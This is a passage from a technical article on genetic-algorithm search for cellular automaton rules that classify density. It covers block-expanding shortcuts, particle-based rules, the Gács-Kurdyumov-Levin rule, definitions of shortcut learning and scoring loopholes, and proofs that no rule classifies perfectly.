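Once blocks spread, the rule no longer has to output 1 for the other patterns with four or five 1s, because a row with many 1s almost certainly contains a long block. Mutation turned some of those outputs back to 0. According to the 1994 analysis, this raised the score further because it made the rule less likely to create a block that was not in the input.

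The two block-expanding tables that Crutchfield and colleagues printed fit this account. Counting their entries gives:

| 1s in the neighbourhood | Number of patterns | Give 1 in the 1-expanding rule | Give 1 in the 0-expanding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 56 | 22 | 24 |
| 4 or 5 | 56 | 24 | 41 |
| 6 or 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Both rules map all 16 extreme patterns to the state that dominates the neighbourhood. In the 1-expanding rule, the remaining 112 outputs barely depend on the local majority. The rule outputs 1 for 43% of patterns with four or five 1s and for 39% of patterns with two or three 1s. The outputs of the 0-expanding rule depend more clearly on the majority, and the corresponding figures are 73% and 43%.

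The 1994 experiments also tried a much simpler search, which repeatedly flips one random bit of a single rule table and keeps the change unless the score falls. It reached block expansion in only a few runs, so the genetic algorithm is clearly better at finding the shortcut, but a population and crossover are not necessary. Only a few changes to the table separate block expansion from a rule that answers correctly for inputs on one side of the threshold and at the far end of the other.

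### Taking one side of a symmetric task

In density classification, swapping every 0 and 1 in the input also swaps the correct answer. A rule with this symmetry at each cell must give opposite outputs for opposite patterns, such as 0010110 and 1101001, so exactly 64 of its 128 outputs are 1s. The hand-designed rule has a slightly different symmetry, in which the pattern is also reversed from left to right, and it too has exactly 64.

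Block-expanding rules treat the two states unequally because only one is the default. Mitchell and colleagues called the move towards such rules symmetry breaking. In their 1993 runs with partial credit, the population clustered around tables with fewer 1s in 14 of 30 runs and around tables with more 1s in the other 16. Neither version has an advantage, but no run kept both, and whichever appeared first tended to take over.

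The population came to favour either 1s or 0s even though exactly half of the inputs in each generation had more 1s than 0s. The researchers had balanced the inputs to avoid biasing the population. If the split had been 51 to 49 in favour of 1s, rules that turn almost everything to 1s would have scored slightly higher than their opposites in the first generation. Even a small lead matters when all the scores are near one half and the program keeps the top 50 rules.

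According to the 1994 account, selection finds the shortcut because favouring one answer immediately raises a rule's score. With all-or-nothing scoring, a rule that specialises in rows with more 0s gets half the inputs right before it can recognise the other half. Each later improvement keeps this default and adds correct answers for the other half, so the second and third stages build on the constant answer. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that this symmetry breaking brings a short-term gain but ultimately prevents the search from finding the best strategies, and they named it the main obstacle.

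The search runs into difficulty when it would have to undo the specialisation. In 1993 Mitchell and colleagues argued that any table with unequal numbers of 0s and 1s will misclassify certain inputs. If more than half the outputs are 0s, some rows with a majority of 1s will lose 1s at the next step, and a row with only a slight majority can then end up with more 0s than 1s. A much better rule therefore has to be close to balanced. But a block-expanding rule that moves towards balance loses part of its safety margin against accidental blocks, and it gains nothing until many other outputs also fit together. Mitchell and colleagues attributed the hand-designed rule's high score to a number of careful balances in its table.

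The two papers date the break differently. The 1993 paper places it in the third stage, because the merged populations of the 30 runs first gathered around equal numbers of 0s and 1s, began to separate into two groups only at about generation 35, and formed two distinct peaks by generation 65. The 1994 paper places it at the very start, when constant-answer rules were selected. The 1994 account seems to explain the outcome better, since a population can contain tables with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s while all its rules already favour the same default.

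Symmetry breaking is well documented as accompanying the plateau, but it is harder to establish that it causes the plateau, and Mitchell and colleagues offered their general claim about genetic algorithms as a hypothesis. The direct test would be to restrict the search to symmetric tables, which they planned to do. They also saw a possible drawback, since lopsided rules might be stepping stones to balanced ones, and excluding them would then make it harder for the search to get started. In their own runs, the lopsided rules had not been stepping stones.

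### Partial credit, drift and noise

Several features of the search itself could also have produced the result, and the Santa Fe group tested some of them.

Partial credit was an obvious possible reason why selection favoured the shortcut. A search that rewards nearly finished rows might favour rules that move rows towards the right answer over rules that finish classifying them. Early block-expanding rules did benefit from partial credit. One of them reduced the 1s in a row from 40% to 17% after 148 steps. The row was not classified, but in that state it would have earned 0.83.

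The second set of 30 runs from 1993, which gave no partial credit but was otherwise the same, led to essentially the same strategies, and the populations split into the same two groups. Partial credit therefore changes the early stages of evolution, as the two lists of stages show, but it doesn't explain the final strategies. The best rules from the first set didn't depend on it for their high scores either, since they scored about as high as they had in training on a separate sample of 300 density-uniform inputs, with 1,000 steps to finish and no partial credit.

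Random drift is another possible explanation. Far more tables have about equal numbers of 0s and 1s than have very unequal numbers, so mutation and crossover push a population towards balanced tables regardless of how well its rules perform. To measure this effect, Mitchell and colleagues made 30 runs in which the program chose survivors at random. By generation 10 most tables were nearly balanced, and they became more balanced as the runs continued.

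The runs with and without selection looked roughly similar for about the first 30 generations, which suggests that drift contributed to the early clustering. After that, the runs with selection had two peaks with a dip between them, while those without it had a single peak in the middle. Drift works against the specialised rules. In a table with 54 1s and 74 0s, a random mutation is more likely to add a 1 than to remove one, so without selection the table would move back towards 64 1s.

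The population might also have settled before it had explored enough alternatives. In another 20 runs, the program rejected a new table if it differed from the surviving ones by fewer than 38 of the 128 bits on average. The rules still ended up in the same two groups. The 1994 paper reports that enforcing diversity did not improve performance, but still suggests that the loss of variety might be part of the problem.

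Sampling noise is a more plausible explanation, at least for the plateau. On 100 inputs, the score of a rule with a true accuracy of 0.9 has a standard deviation of 0.03, while a good block-expanding rule and the hand-designed rule differ by only about 0.05 on density-uniform inputs.

Comparisons within a generation are somewhat more reliable than that figure suggests, because all the rules face the same inputs. Suppose one rule is right on 92% of inputs and another on 94%, and that on 6% of inputs exactly one of them is right. In a sample of 100, the better rule will still fail to outscore the other a little more than a quarter of the time. It will often survive anyway, since the program keeps 20 rules. Improvements of half a percentage point are almost impossible to detect with a sample of this size.

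Most of the 100 inputs contribute nothing to such a comparison. Any refined block-expanding rule gets almost all the rows on its default side right, as well as the rows at the other extreme. The 1994 paper estimated that fewer than half of the inputs still distinguished one rule from another at this stage. (Changing the inputs as the rules improve is one remedy.)

In a small experiment, the researchers started the search with a population in which every table differed from the hand-designed rule by one bit. The search did not recover and keep that rule, because testing on 100 inputs was too noisy to distinguish it reliably from its slightly worse neighbours.

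Noise can't explain why the search finds block expansion, because the rise from 0.5 to 0.8 is several times larger than the sampling error. Noise also doesn't seem to be the only reason for the plateau. The 1993 runs stopped at the same strategies even though they used 300 inputs per generation and repeated scores for the same rule varied by only about 0.015. When the group later reduced the number of inputs to 100 to save computing time, the results did not change significantly. If a much better rule had been one or two mutations away from the block-expanding ones, a sample of 300 would probably have been enough to reveal it.

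### Flat regions and rare rules

Researchers often describe a search space as a landscape in which each candidate is a place, its score is the height, and candidates one mutation apart are neighbours. A genetic algorithm does well where the landscape slopes up towards the best candidates. On this task, a clear slope leads from constant answers to block expansion, and nearly every run followed it. Beyond block expansion, the landscape is almost flat. Mitchell and colleagues noted in 1993 that an adequate rule with a balanced table has a great many neighbours that are not markedly better, so scores there do little to guide the search.

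There are also more balanced tables to search, about five times as many with 64 1s as with 54. The order of the table, which helped so much in the second stage, may now hinder the search too. Outputs that have to work together in a balanced rule are scattered along the string, so a single cut is unlikely to pass them on as a group.

*Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) took the nine successes in 300 runs as clear evidence that a genetic algorithm has great difficulty finding good solutions in this space. That is a 3% success rate, but with so few successes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. It is not a measure of how many good rules exist, since the 300 runs together tested at most about 2.4 million tables. It also describes only one algorithm with one group of settings, but when Crutchfield and colleagues varied the settings, none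 of the variations gave better rules or reached the best ones faster.

Good rules don't seem to be isolated in the search space. In preliminary experiments, Mitchell and colleagues started the search from mutated copies of the hand-designed rule and found many different rule tables that work in much the same way. Some scored between the block-expanding rules and the original, so there may be a gradual route to it. The usual runs start far from that route, and the early improvements they find lead to block expansion.

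Other searches have done better on the same task. Crutchfield and colleagues put the test score of the best radius-3 rules then known at about 0.85 on 149 cells, which they thought was close to the limit. The better of the two block-expanding rules they printed scored 0.656. *Gene Expression Programming*, which introduced a different evolutionary method, reported two rules with accuracies of about 82.5%, higher than any rule written by hand. Its scoring gave just one point to a rule that turned every input to the same state, however many it got right, which removes most of the early reward for always giving the same answer. The search also used fair-coin inputs and a different way of building rules, so its success can't be credited to the scoring alone.

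## What a rule that compares regions does differently

Nine of the 300 runs in the 1998 account ended with particle rules. Under these rules, a region of 1s can take over a neighbouring region of 0s only if it is the larger of the two, so a long block of 1s doesn't settle the answer by itself. Crutchfield and colleagues published two such rules from different runs. The better one scores 0.775 on fair-coin rows of 149 cells and 0.728 on rows of 999 cells, where block expansion is hardly better than chance.

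### Two kinds of boundary

For the first few steps, the better rule behaves much like the local majority rule. Stretches with mostly 1s become all 1s and stretches with mostly 0s become all 0s, which appear as black and white regions in a space-time diagram. In two examples on 149 cells, this took eight steps.

The majority rule would freeze the row at this point, but this rule keeps changing it because the two ends of a region behave differently. A boundary from black to white, read left to right, stays where it is. At a boundary from white to black, a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s grows by one cell per step in each direction.

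Each checkerboard therefore expands at the same speed into the white region on its left and the black region on its right, and it reaches the far end of the shorter region first. If that is the white region, the checkerboard's left edge then meets the black region beyond, which starts to advance into the checkerboard at three cells per step. The checkerboard's right edge moves away at only one cell per step, so the black front catches it unless something else happens first. The white region is then gone, and the black regions on either side of it have joined.

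The Santa Fe group called these boundaries particles, because each keeps its shape and speed until it hits another. The better rule has these:

| Boundary, from left to right | Movement |
|---|---|
| Black, white | Stands still |
| White, black | Opens into a checkerboard |
| White, checkerboard | 1 cell per step to the left |
| Checkerboard, black | 1 cell per step to the right |
| Black, checkerboard | 3 cells per step to the right |
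| Checkerboard, white | 3 cells per step to the left |

### One comparison in numbers

Suppose a white region of 20 cells is followed by a black region of 28, with a long black region to the left of the pair and a long white region to the right. Positions are measured from the left end of the 20 white cells, ignoring the few cells that each boundary occupies.

| Step | Position | Event |
|---|---|---|
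| 0 | 20 | The white-to-black boundary opens into a checkerboard |
| 20 | 0 | The checkerboard has crossed the white region, and the black region beyond starts to advance to the right |
| 28 | 48 | The checkerboard has crossed the black region, and the white region beyond starts to advance to the left |
| 32 | 36 | The two fast fronts meet and form a new stationary boundary |

The 48 cells started as 28 black and 20 white and are now 36 black and 12 white. The black front had a head start of eight steps, equal to the difference in length between the two regions, and gained cells from it at three per step.

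For a white region of length W and a black one of length B, the same arithmetic gives 2B − W black cells and 2W − B white cells, so the difference between the two lengths triples. The new boundary lies 2(B − W) cells from the point where the checkerboard began, which is the shift that Crutchfield and colleagues calculated. If one region is more than twice as long as the other, one of these lengths is negative. In that case, the fast front catches the far edge of the checkerboard before that edge has crossed the longer region, and the shorter region disappears.

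The position of the new boundary records the result of the comparison and affects the next comparison, with regions further away, so the rule combines evidence over longer and longer distances. The edge of a spreading block, by contrast, keeps moving regardless of what it crosses.

To check that the rules work this way, the group built models containing only the boundaries, their speeds and their collisions, plus statistics on the regions present once the row had settled. The models predicted test scores very close to the measured ones.

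### Scores on larger rings

Das and colleagues measured the hand-designed rule of Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin in the same way, so the table includes it alongside the evolved rules.

| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better block-expanding rule | 0.656 | 0.523 | 0.504 |
| Weaker particle rule | 0.766 | 0.687 | 0.641 |
| Better particle rule | 0.775 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule | 0.816 | 0.766 | 0.757 |

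A rule that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, so the margin above 0.5 is what a rule gains from using its input. When the input grows from 149 to 999 cells, the better particle rule keeps about five sixths of that margin, the weaker one keeps about half, and the block-expanding rule keeps less than a thirtieth.

The two particle rules differ by 0.009 on 149 cells and by 0.087 on 999 cells, so a test on 149 cells alone would have made them look almost equal.

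Rules that use moving boundaries do not always work on large rings, either. Das and colleagues described another particle rule, from a different run, whose score fell from 0.697 on 149 cells to 0.580 and then 0.522 on larger rings.

### Where the better rule goes wrong

The better rule almost always reaches a uniform row within the time limit, so nearly all its errors are wrong answers rather than unfinished runs. On one set of 10,000 random rows, it took 81 steps on average and never more than 227. It was right on 81% of the rows with more 0s and 74% of those with more 1s.

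Some of these errors happen before any comparison starts. In one published example, 48% of the input cells held a 1. After eight steps, the black regions covered 65 cells and the white regions 44, with the rest of the row in checkerboards and boundaries. The comparisons then worked properly but gave the wrong answer, because the sizes of the regions no longer reflected the input.

Other errors come from the order in which regions meet. In a second example, 52% of the input cells were black (1s), and after eight steps there were still more black cells than white, 65 to 61. But some of the black regions were surrounded by white ones. The checkerboards cut these black regions off, the white regions around them merged, and the merged region then replaced the remaining black cells.

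Suppose a ring of 149 cells has settled into regions of 64 black, 35 white, 15 black and 35 white cells, in that order. Black leads by 79 to 70. The region of 15 black cells is much shorter than its white neighbours, so at the published speeds it disappears after about 30 steps. This leaves a single white region of 85 cells, which wins against the remaining 64 black cells. If the 15 black cells had been next to the other 64, black would have won by 79 to 70.

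Crutchfield and colleagues attribute the fall from 0.775 to 0.728 to errors of this kind, which they found become more frequent as the ring grows. A larger ring has more regions, and the rule has to settle small local contests before it can compare the totals. Those contests can eliminate cells early that would have been decisive at the end.

### When 85 cells lose to 64

The weaker particle rule works in the same way, except that stripes with the pattern 011 replace the checkerboard and the roles of the two boundaries are reversed. The boundary from black to white opens, while the one from white to black is stable but drifts to the right at one cell per step.

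The left edge of the stripes does not move, so the black region between it and the drifting boundary shrinks by one cell per step. The right edge of the stripes moves through the white region at 1.5 cells per step, while the far end of that region drifts away at one cell per step, so the white region shrinks by only half a cell per step. A black region therefore disappears twice as fast as a white region of the same length.

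In the published example, 52% of the input cells held a 1, and the row settled into 85 black cells next to 64 white ones. The black region takes 85 ÷ 1 = 85 steps to disappear, while the white one would take 64 ÷ ½ = 128. The black region therefore disappears first, even though it is longer, and the ring holds only 0s by step 165. The better rule, whose speeds are equal, classified the same input correctly.

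When two neighbouring regions compete, white wins whenever it is more than half as long as black. If nothing offset this bias, the rule would turn nearly every closely balanced row to all 0s and score about 0.5. It scores 0.766 on 149 cells, so the earlier stage, in which the regions form, presumably favours black. The example fits this, since an input with 52% 1s became 57% black. Biases that roughly cancel at the size used in the search need not cancel at other sizes, which may partly explain why this rule's score falls more than the better rule's on large rings.

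### From spreading blocks to comparing regions

An ancestor of the better rule had unequal speeds too. Crutchfield and colleagues traced its line of descent through the run and measured the test scores afterwards.

| Generation | Training score | Test score on 149 cells | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.500 | Answers all 1s except on rows with very few 1s |
| 13 | 0.82 | 0.513 | Spreads blocks of 0s |
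| 17 | 0.92 | 0.595 | Mostly compares regions, at unequal speeds |
| 18 | 0.98 | 0.691 | Mostly compares regions, at equal speeds |
| 33 | 0.97 | 0.735 | Compares regions and no longer spreads blocks |

In this run, unlike in the 1993 runs, block expansion led to a better strategy. The generation-13 rule spread a block of 0s on 86 of 100 random rows with more 1s than 0s, and the generation-17 rule did so on 12. In generation 17 the black-to-white boundary still drifted at a third of a cell per step, which favoured black, but in generation 18 it stood still. The final rule appeared in generation 64.

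By chance, a checkerboard was already present in generation 8, when it had no use. Changing the table entries that sustain it affected neither the training score nor the test score. By generation 17, the same change lowered the training score from 0.92 to 0.86 and the test score from 0.595 to 0.54. Evolutionary biologists use the term exaptation for a trait that arises without a function and acquires one later. A run that reached block expansion without a checkerboard would have needed more changes to get this far, which may help explain why so few runs did.

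After generation 18, the test score rose from 0.691 to 0.775, although the training score was already 0.98 and had almost no room to rise. On density-uniform inputs, selection could barely distinguish a rule that occasionally spread blocks from one that had stopped doing so.

The final table contains 63 ones and 65 zeros. This agrees with the 1993 argument that a rule much better than block expansion must have a nearly balanced table.

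### The Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule

The hand-designed rule needs only two lines. Write s(i) for the state of cell i:

- If s(i) = 0, the next state is the majority of s(i), s(i − 1) and s(i − 3).
- If s(i) = 1, the next state is the majority of s(i), s(i + 1) and s(i + 3).

A 0 therefore becomes 1 only if its first and third neighbours on the left are both 1. A 1 becomes 0 only if its first and third neighbours on the right are both 0. Applying this to a boundary between 1s and 0s produces the familiar checkerboard:

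```
step 0    1111111100000000
step 1    1111111010000000
step 2    1111110101000000
step 3    1111101010100000
```

A boundary with 0s on the left and 1s on the right doesn't move, because the cells on each side of it depend only on neighbours with their own state. Das and colleagues noted that the best rule from their search has the same regions, boundaries, speeds and collisions as the hand-designed rule. The formula shows that left and right are swapped between the two rules, which makes no difference to the task. Das and colleagues attributed the remaining gap in test scores to asymmetries in the evolved rule that the hand-designed rule doesn't have.

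The rule's inventors introduced it in 1978 to test a conjecture about noise, not to count 1s (Mendonça and Simões, 2017, *Density classification performance and ergodicity of the Gacs-Kurdyumov-Levin cellular automaton model IV*). The conjecture was, roughly, that a one-dimensional system with local interactions must eventually lose all information about its starting state if every cell can make random errors. Mitchell and colleagues described the practical goal as storing a single bit reliably, with a row of nearly all 0s representing one value and a row of nearly all 1s the other. Such a memory has to correct small groups of wrong cells, and a rule that always removes a small minority may also remove one that is nearly half the row.

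The block of seven 1s that fills the entire ring under the 1-expanding rule shows the difference. Under the Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule it disappears in 11 steps:

```
step 0    00111111100000000000
step 2    00111110101000000000
step 4    00111010101010000000
step 6    00100010101010100000
step 8    00000000000010101000
step 10   00000000000000000010
step 11   00000000000000000000
```

The checkerboard grows until its left edge has crossed the block. Then the 0s advance from the left at three cells per step and overtake it.

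Levin, one of the inventors, later proved in *Self-stabilization of Circular Arrays of Automata* (2006) that this works for any arrangement of a small enough minority. On a ring with more than about 3k^1.77 cells, k minority cells always vanish. For a ring of 149 cells, the guarantee covers up to nine minority cells.

The rule scored about 0.98 on density-uniform inputs. This score includes partial credit for each correct cell, but partial credit can't have added much because most of the rule's errors end in the wrong uniform state. Mitchell and colleagues also measured its accuracy at different densities, as they had for a block-expanding rule. All its errors were at densities near one half, where it misclassified about 30% of inputs, and the range of densities with errors narrowed as the ring grew. The block-expanding rule had made its worst errors at densities to one side of one half.

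### Size helps at a fixed density

Test scores fall from 0.816 to 0.757 as the ring grows, even though the range of errors narrows, because the densities of fair-coin rows approach one half somewhat faster than that range contracts around it. *Simply modified GKL density classifiers that reach consensus faster* (Mendonça, 2019) reports an intermediate score of 0.792 on 299 cells, using a million random rows.

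Holding the density fixed removes this effect. In *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees*, Bušić, Fatès and colleagues (2011) set each cell to 1 with a fixed probability and ran 100,000 rows at each ring size, for several probabilities just below one half. Apart from a dip on very small rings, the Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule became more accurate as the ring grew. The ring size needed for a given accuracy rose steeply as the density went from 0.45 to 0.48, and at 0.49 accuracy barely improved with size. Mendonça and Simões reported that, on rings of 400 to 3,200 cells, the rule was right about 85% of the time at a density of 0.52 and reached 95% only once the density was about 0.53 or higher.

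A rule that compares regions has more evidence to use in a larger ring at the same density, and a misleading stretch can spread only if it wins the comparison with neighbouring stretches. Block expansion does worse as the ring grows, because a larger ring contains more misleading blocks.

Comparing regions faster doesn't by itself make the comparison more reliable. Mendonça changed the neighbours used in the vote from the first and third to the first and eleventh, so that boundaries could travel faster. On 299 cells, the modified rule finished in about 68 steps instead of 175, but its accuracy was 0.788, slightly below the original's 0.792.

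Whether the errors at a fixed density eventually vanish is a mathematical question about infinite rows. Bušić and colleagues conjectured that the Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule classifies these rows correctly at every density except one half. In *Restricted density classification in one dimension*, Taati (2015) proved this for random rows with a density close enough to 0 or 1, but left the densities in between open.

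Even a proof of the whole conjecture would apply only to random rows, since no rule is right on every input at every size. Taati pointed out that the Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule misclassifies some rows at densities close to any given value, including rows made almost entirely of 1s. These rows have to be large and carefully nested, with each group of 1s placed so that the surrounding 0s eliminate it before it can join the next. Random sampling would practically never produce such a row, but it often produces the blocks that mislead a block-expanding rule.

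## How a shortcut differs from overfitting, approximation and a scoring loophole

Every rule described so far, including the Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule, misclassifies some inputs, so errors alone don't make a rule a shortcut. The kind of test that exposes the errors is a better way to identify one.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) classified decision rules by the data they work on. An overfitted rule works on the training data but not on new data from the same distribution. A shortcut works on both but fails on data from a different distribution, while the intended solution works on all three.

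Their example is a small neural network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed, because it had learned positions rather than shapes. Counting white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

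This scheme has no separate place for a rule that is merely imperfect, and it takes for granted that the score is correct for each input. Adding those two possibilities gives four definitions:

| Term | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | The rule is right on the inputs used in the search, but much less often on fresh inputs drawn in the same way | Draw fresh inputs |
| Shortcut | The rule is right on fresh inputs drawn in the same way, but depends on a clue and fails where the clue no longer goes with the right answer | Change the densities or the ring size |
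| Approximation | The rule makes errors, but its accuracy holds up across the inputs and sizes that the task covers | Make the same changes and look for a collapse |
| Scoring loophole | The rule earns credit for outputs that the designer would count as wrong | Check the outputs on the same inputs |

A reasonable definition of a shortcut counts only failures on tests that someone could have described without knowing the rule, such as random rows at another density or ring size. Without some restriction, every approximation would be a shortcut, because any imperfect rule fails completely on a test set made up only of its own errors. The nested rows that defeat the Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule don't qualify, because a tester has to design them to make that rule fail.

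Someone also has to decide what the task covers. Geirhos and colleagues admitted that the choice of intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations.

### Three formal definitions from 2026

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, proposed a formal condition for language models that learn from rewards for correct answers. They split an input into a causal feature C, which a model needs in order to derive the answer, and a shortcut feature S, which correlates with the answer only in the training data. If R is the reward, their condition on the training data is

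R ⊥ C | S.

In words, C does not further help predict the reward once S is known, but this stops being true on other data. Chen and colleagues also assume that S is much easier to learn than C, and conclude that training then favours a model that uses only S.

The stars and moons satisfy the condition exactly, because position determines the answer in every training picture. Block expansion fails the condition. If knowing whether a row contains a run of seven or more 1s made its majority state redundant, a rule that only looked for runs would score as well as one that counted the 1s. But the idealised run detector scores about 0.92 on density-uniform inputs, while a perfect classifier scores 1.

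The gap looks larger when measured as information. Learning which state has the majority gives one bit, since both answers are equally likely. By the run formula, learning whether the row contains a run gives about 0.6 of that bit, so the majority still adds about 0.4. Chen and colleagues allow for a small remainder, but 0.4 of a bit is not small. The condition comes close to holding only on inputs far from density one half, where the detector is almost always right.

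Block expansion is therefore a shortcut under the definition of Geirhos and colleagues but not under this one. A search can evidently settle on a clue that is less good than the intended computation. Selection in the Santa Fe runs would have favoured a rule that compares regions, because such a rule scores higher, but only 9 runs in 300 ended with one. The other assumption, that the shortcut is much easier to find, holds here and probably explains most of the result.

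*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) instead requires that the shortcut feature carry information about the answer that the core feature lacks during training, and that it carry none after deployment. The presence of a run can never meet this requirement, because the majority already determines the answer.

Their definition fits problems in which the legitimate features predict the answer imperfectly. They trained models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a problem. One model had an R² of 0.85 on ordinary test problems, where 1 is a perfect prediction. They then stretched the problems' numerical values in a way that didn't affect either algorithm, and the R² fell to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching leaves unchanged had an R² of 0.45 on both the ordinary and the stretched problems.

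Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, measured shortcuts on pairs of inputs for which two features conflict. For each kind of conflict, they calculate how often the classifier gives both inputs the same answer, minus how often the two right answers agree. The idealised detector gives the most extreme values possible:

| Pair of rows | Detector gives the same answer | Right answers agree | Difference |
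|---|---|---|---|
| Same majority, but only one row has a run | Never (0) | Always (1) | −1 |
| Different majorities, but both rows have a run or neither does | Always (1) | Never (0) | 1 |

The shortcut bias is half the distance between the two differences, (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, which is the maximum.

This measure identifies block expansion correctly, but it can't distinguish shortcuts from approximations. Li and colleagues proved that any classifier with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has a shortcut feature relative to the core feature. The classifier's own two-valued output is one such feature, because the classifier's answer always matches it when it conflicts with the right answer. A rule that was wrong on one input in a million could therefore have a bias of 1.

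The 2020 account is less precise than any of these three, but it classifies the known cases best with an added restriction on the test inputs.

### Sorting the cases

Mitchell and colleagues saw clear overfitting in some early tests, which scored rules on a small, fixed set of inputs and always inspected the row after the same number of steps. The search produced rules that switched the whole row endlessly between all 0s and all 1s. For the inputs in the set, the row happened to be in the right state when the program inspected it, but it would have been wrong one step later. The rules did very poorly on a different set of inputs.

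Luck can produce such rules because a search tries so many candidates. If each answer is a coin toss, about 1 rule in 1,000 will be right on all of 10 fixed inputs, so a run that tests 8,000 rules will find about eight of them. On 100 fixed inputs, the luckiest of 8,000 such rules would be right on about 68.

The flipping rules also exploited a scoring loophole. The task requires the row to reach the right state and stay there, but the program checked only one step. Fresh inputs in every generation deal with the overfitting, but the loophole needs a separate fix. Packard scored rules over several final steps, while Mitchell and colleagues drew the number of steps at random, although they thought this might be unnecessary.

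Partial credit was a simpler loophole, since a row that was far from uniform could still earn most of a point. Researchers often call the use of such flaws reward hacking. Chen and colleagues treat shortcut learning as the form that reward hacking takes in reasoning tasks, but in density classification a shortcut can appear without reward hacking. When the Santa Fe group gave credit only for fully correct rows, the search still found block expansion. The problem was in which inputs the program drew, since the scoring of each input was now sound.

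| Rule | Density-uniform inputs, 149 cells | Fair-coin inputs, 999 cells | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads blocks of eight or more 0s | about 0.9 | 0.504 | Shortcut |
| Better particle rule | about 0.97 | 0.728 | Approximation |
| Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule | about 0.98 | 0.757 | Approximation |

Some cases could be classed as either a shortcut or overfitting. Mitchell and colleagues described the block length as over-fitted to rings of 149 cells. By the definitions above, it is part of the shortcut, because the length works well on new inputs of that size and fails only at other sizes. But if the search should also have sampled ring sizes, then it had a sample of one, and the rules overfitted it. The classification depends on what counts as drawing inputs "in the same way".

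One of the particle rules that Das and colleagues described is even harder to classify, because its mechanism is an approximation but its scores resemble a shortcut's. It works by moving boundaries, like the other particle rules, but on large rings it does hardly better than block expansion. Some ancestors of the better particle rule also combined both strategies.

### Why no rule is right at every size

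Land and Belew proved in 1995 that every two-state rule with a finite radius misclassifies some input at some ring size. Chau, Siu and Yan, in *One Dimensional nary Density Classification Using Two Cellular Automaton Rules*, and later Bušić and colleagues gave similar short proofs. They showed that a perfect rule would have to keep the number of 1s constant, which would prevent it from finishing the task.

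Suppose a perfect rule with radius 3 exists. Then the majority value can never switch between 0 and 1 during a run. A cell that holds a 0 and has three 0s on each side must also stay at 0, because the rule has to leave a row of all 0s unchanged. The same is true for 1s.

Now suppose the number of 1s in some row rises by at least one in a single step. Place 19 copies of this row end to end, add a long stretch of 0s and a long stretch of 1s, and join the ends to form a ring. Choose the lengths of the two stretches so that 0s outnumber 1s by exactly one in the whole ring.

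Within the chain of copies, each cell has the same neighbours as on the original ring, so the 19 copies should gain at least 19 1s. The two long stretches should stay as they are. Exceptions can occur only at the three joins: between the copies and the 0s, between the 0s and the 1s, and between the 1s and the copies. Each join can affect three cells on either side, so together they can reduce the gain by at most 18. The ring still gains at least one 1, which makes 1s the majority, and a perfect rule can't change which digit is in the majority.

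Swapping 0s and 1s gives the same contradiction for a row that loses a 1. A perfect rule would therefore have to preserve the number of 1s at every step. But then it could never turn a row with a single 1 into all 0s, so no perfect rule exists. For another radius r, the argument needs 6r + 1 copies.

Bušić and colleagues extended the result to rules with random updates and to grids of any dimension. They also pointed out that, although the theorem rules out perfect accuracy, rules with random updates can come as close to it as one likes.

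Preserving the number of 1s is a problem only because the row has to end up uniform. In *Necessary conditions for density classification by cellular automata*, Capcarrère and Sipper (2001) proved that any perfect classifier must preserve this number, whatever form its answer takes, and that exactly half the outputs in its rule table must be 1s. At radius 3, their proof of the second condition uses a ring of 128 cells in which each of the 128 neighbourhood patterns occurs once. Half of these cells hold a 1. The next row consists of the table's 128 outputs and must have the same number of 1s, so 64 of the outputs are 1s.

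Mitchell and colleagues had argued informally that a good rule needs a nearly balanced table, and this result proves that a perfect rule needs an exactly balanced one. Balance is not sufficient, however, since the Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin rule has a balanced table, with 64 1s, but doesn't preserve the number of 1s in the row.

### Exact solutions to altered tasks

Rule 184 is a radius-1 rule that preserves the number of 1s. The 184 comes from reading the eight outputs of the rule's table as a binary number. Researchers use the rule as a simple model of traffic, in which each 1 is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise waits.

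Capcarrere, Sipper and Tomassini proved in *Two-state, r = 1 Cellular Automaton that Classifies Density* (1996) that this rule classifies every input correctly if one reads the answer from pairs of adjacent cells instead. After N/2 steps, rounded up, a row that started with more 1s has at least one pair of adjacent 1s and no adjacent 0s. A row that started with more 0s has at least one pair of adjacent 0s and no adjacent 1s.

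Two adjacent cells that match are then always in the majority state, whereas even seven matching cells in a row are weak evidence of the majority in a nearly balanced input. The pair is reliable because rule 184 moves the surplus 0s in a group of adjacent 0s right and the surplus 1s in a group of adjacent 1s left. These cancel when they meet, so only the majority state has any surplus left at the end.

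In *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, Fukś obtained the original output, a uniform row, by adding a second stage. All the cells run rule 184 for (N − 2)/2 steps, then switch to rule 232, the local majority rule, for (N − 1)/2 steps, with both counts rounded down. On 149 cells this takes 73 + 74 = 147 steps, about half the limit in the Santa Fe experiments.

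The 11-cell row that the local majority rule froze in the wrong state now comes out right:

```
rule 184   step 0   1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 1
           step 1   1 0 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 1
           step 2   0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 1
           step 3   1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 0
           step 4   0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 1
rule 232   step 5   1 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
           step 6   0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 1
           step 7   1 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1
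           step 8   1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1
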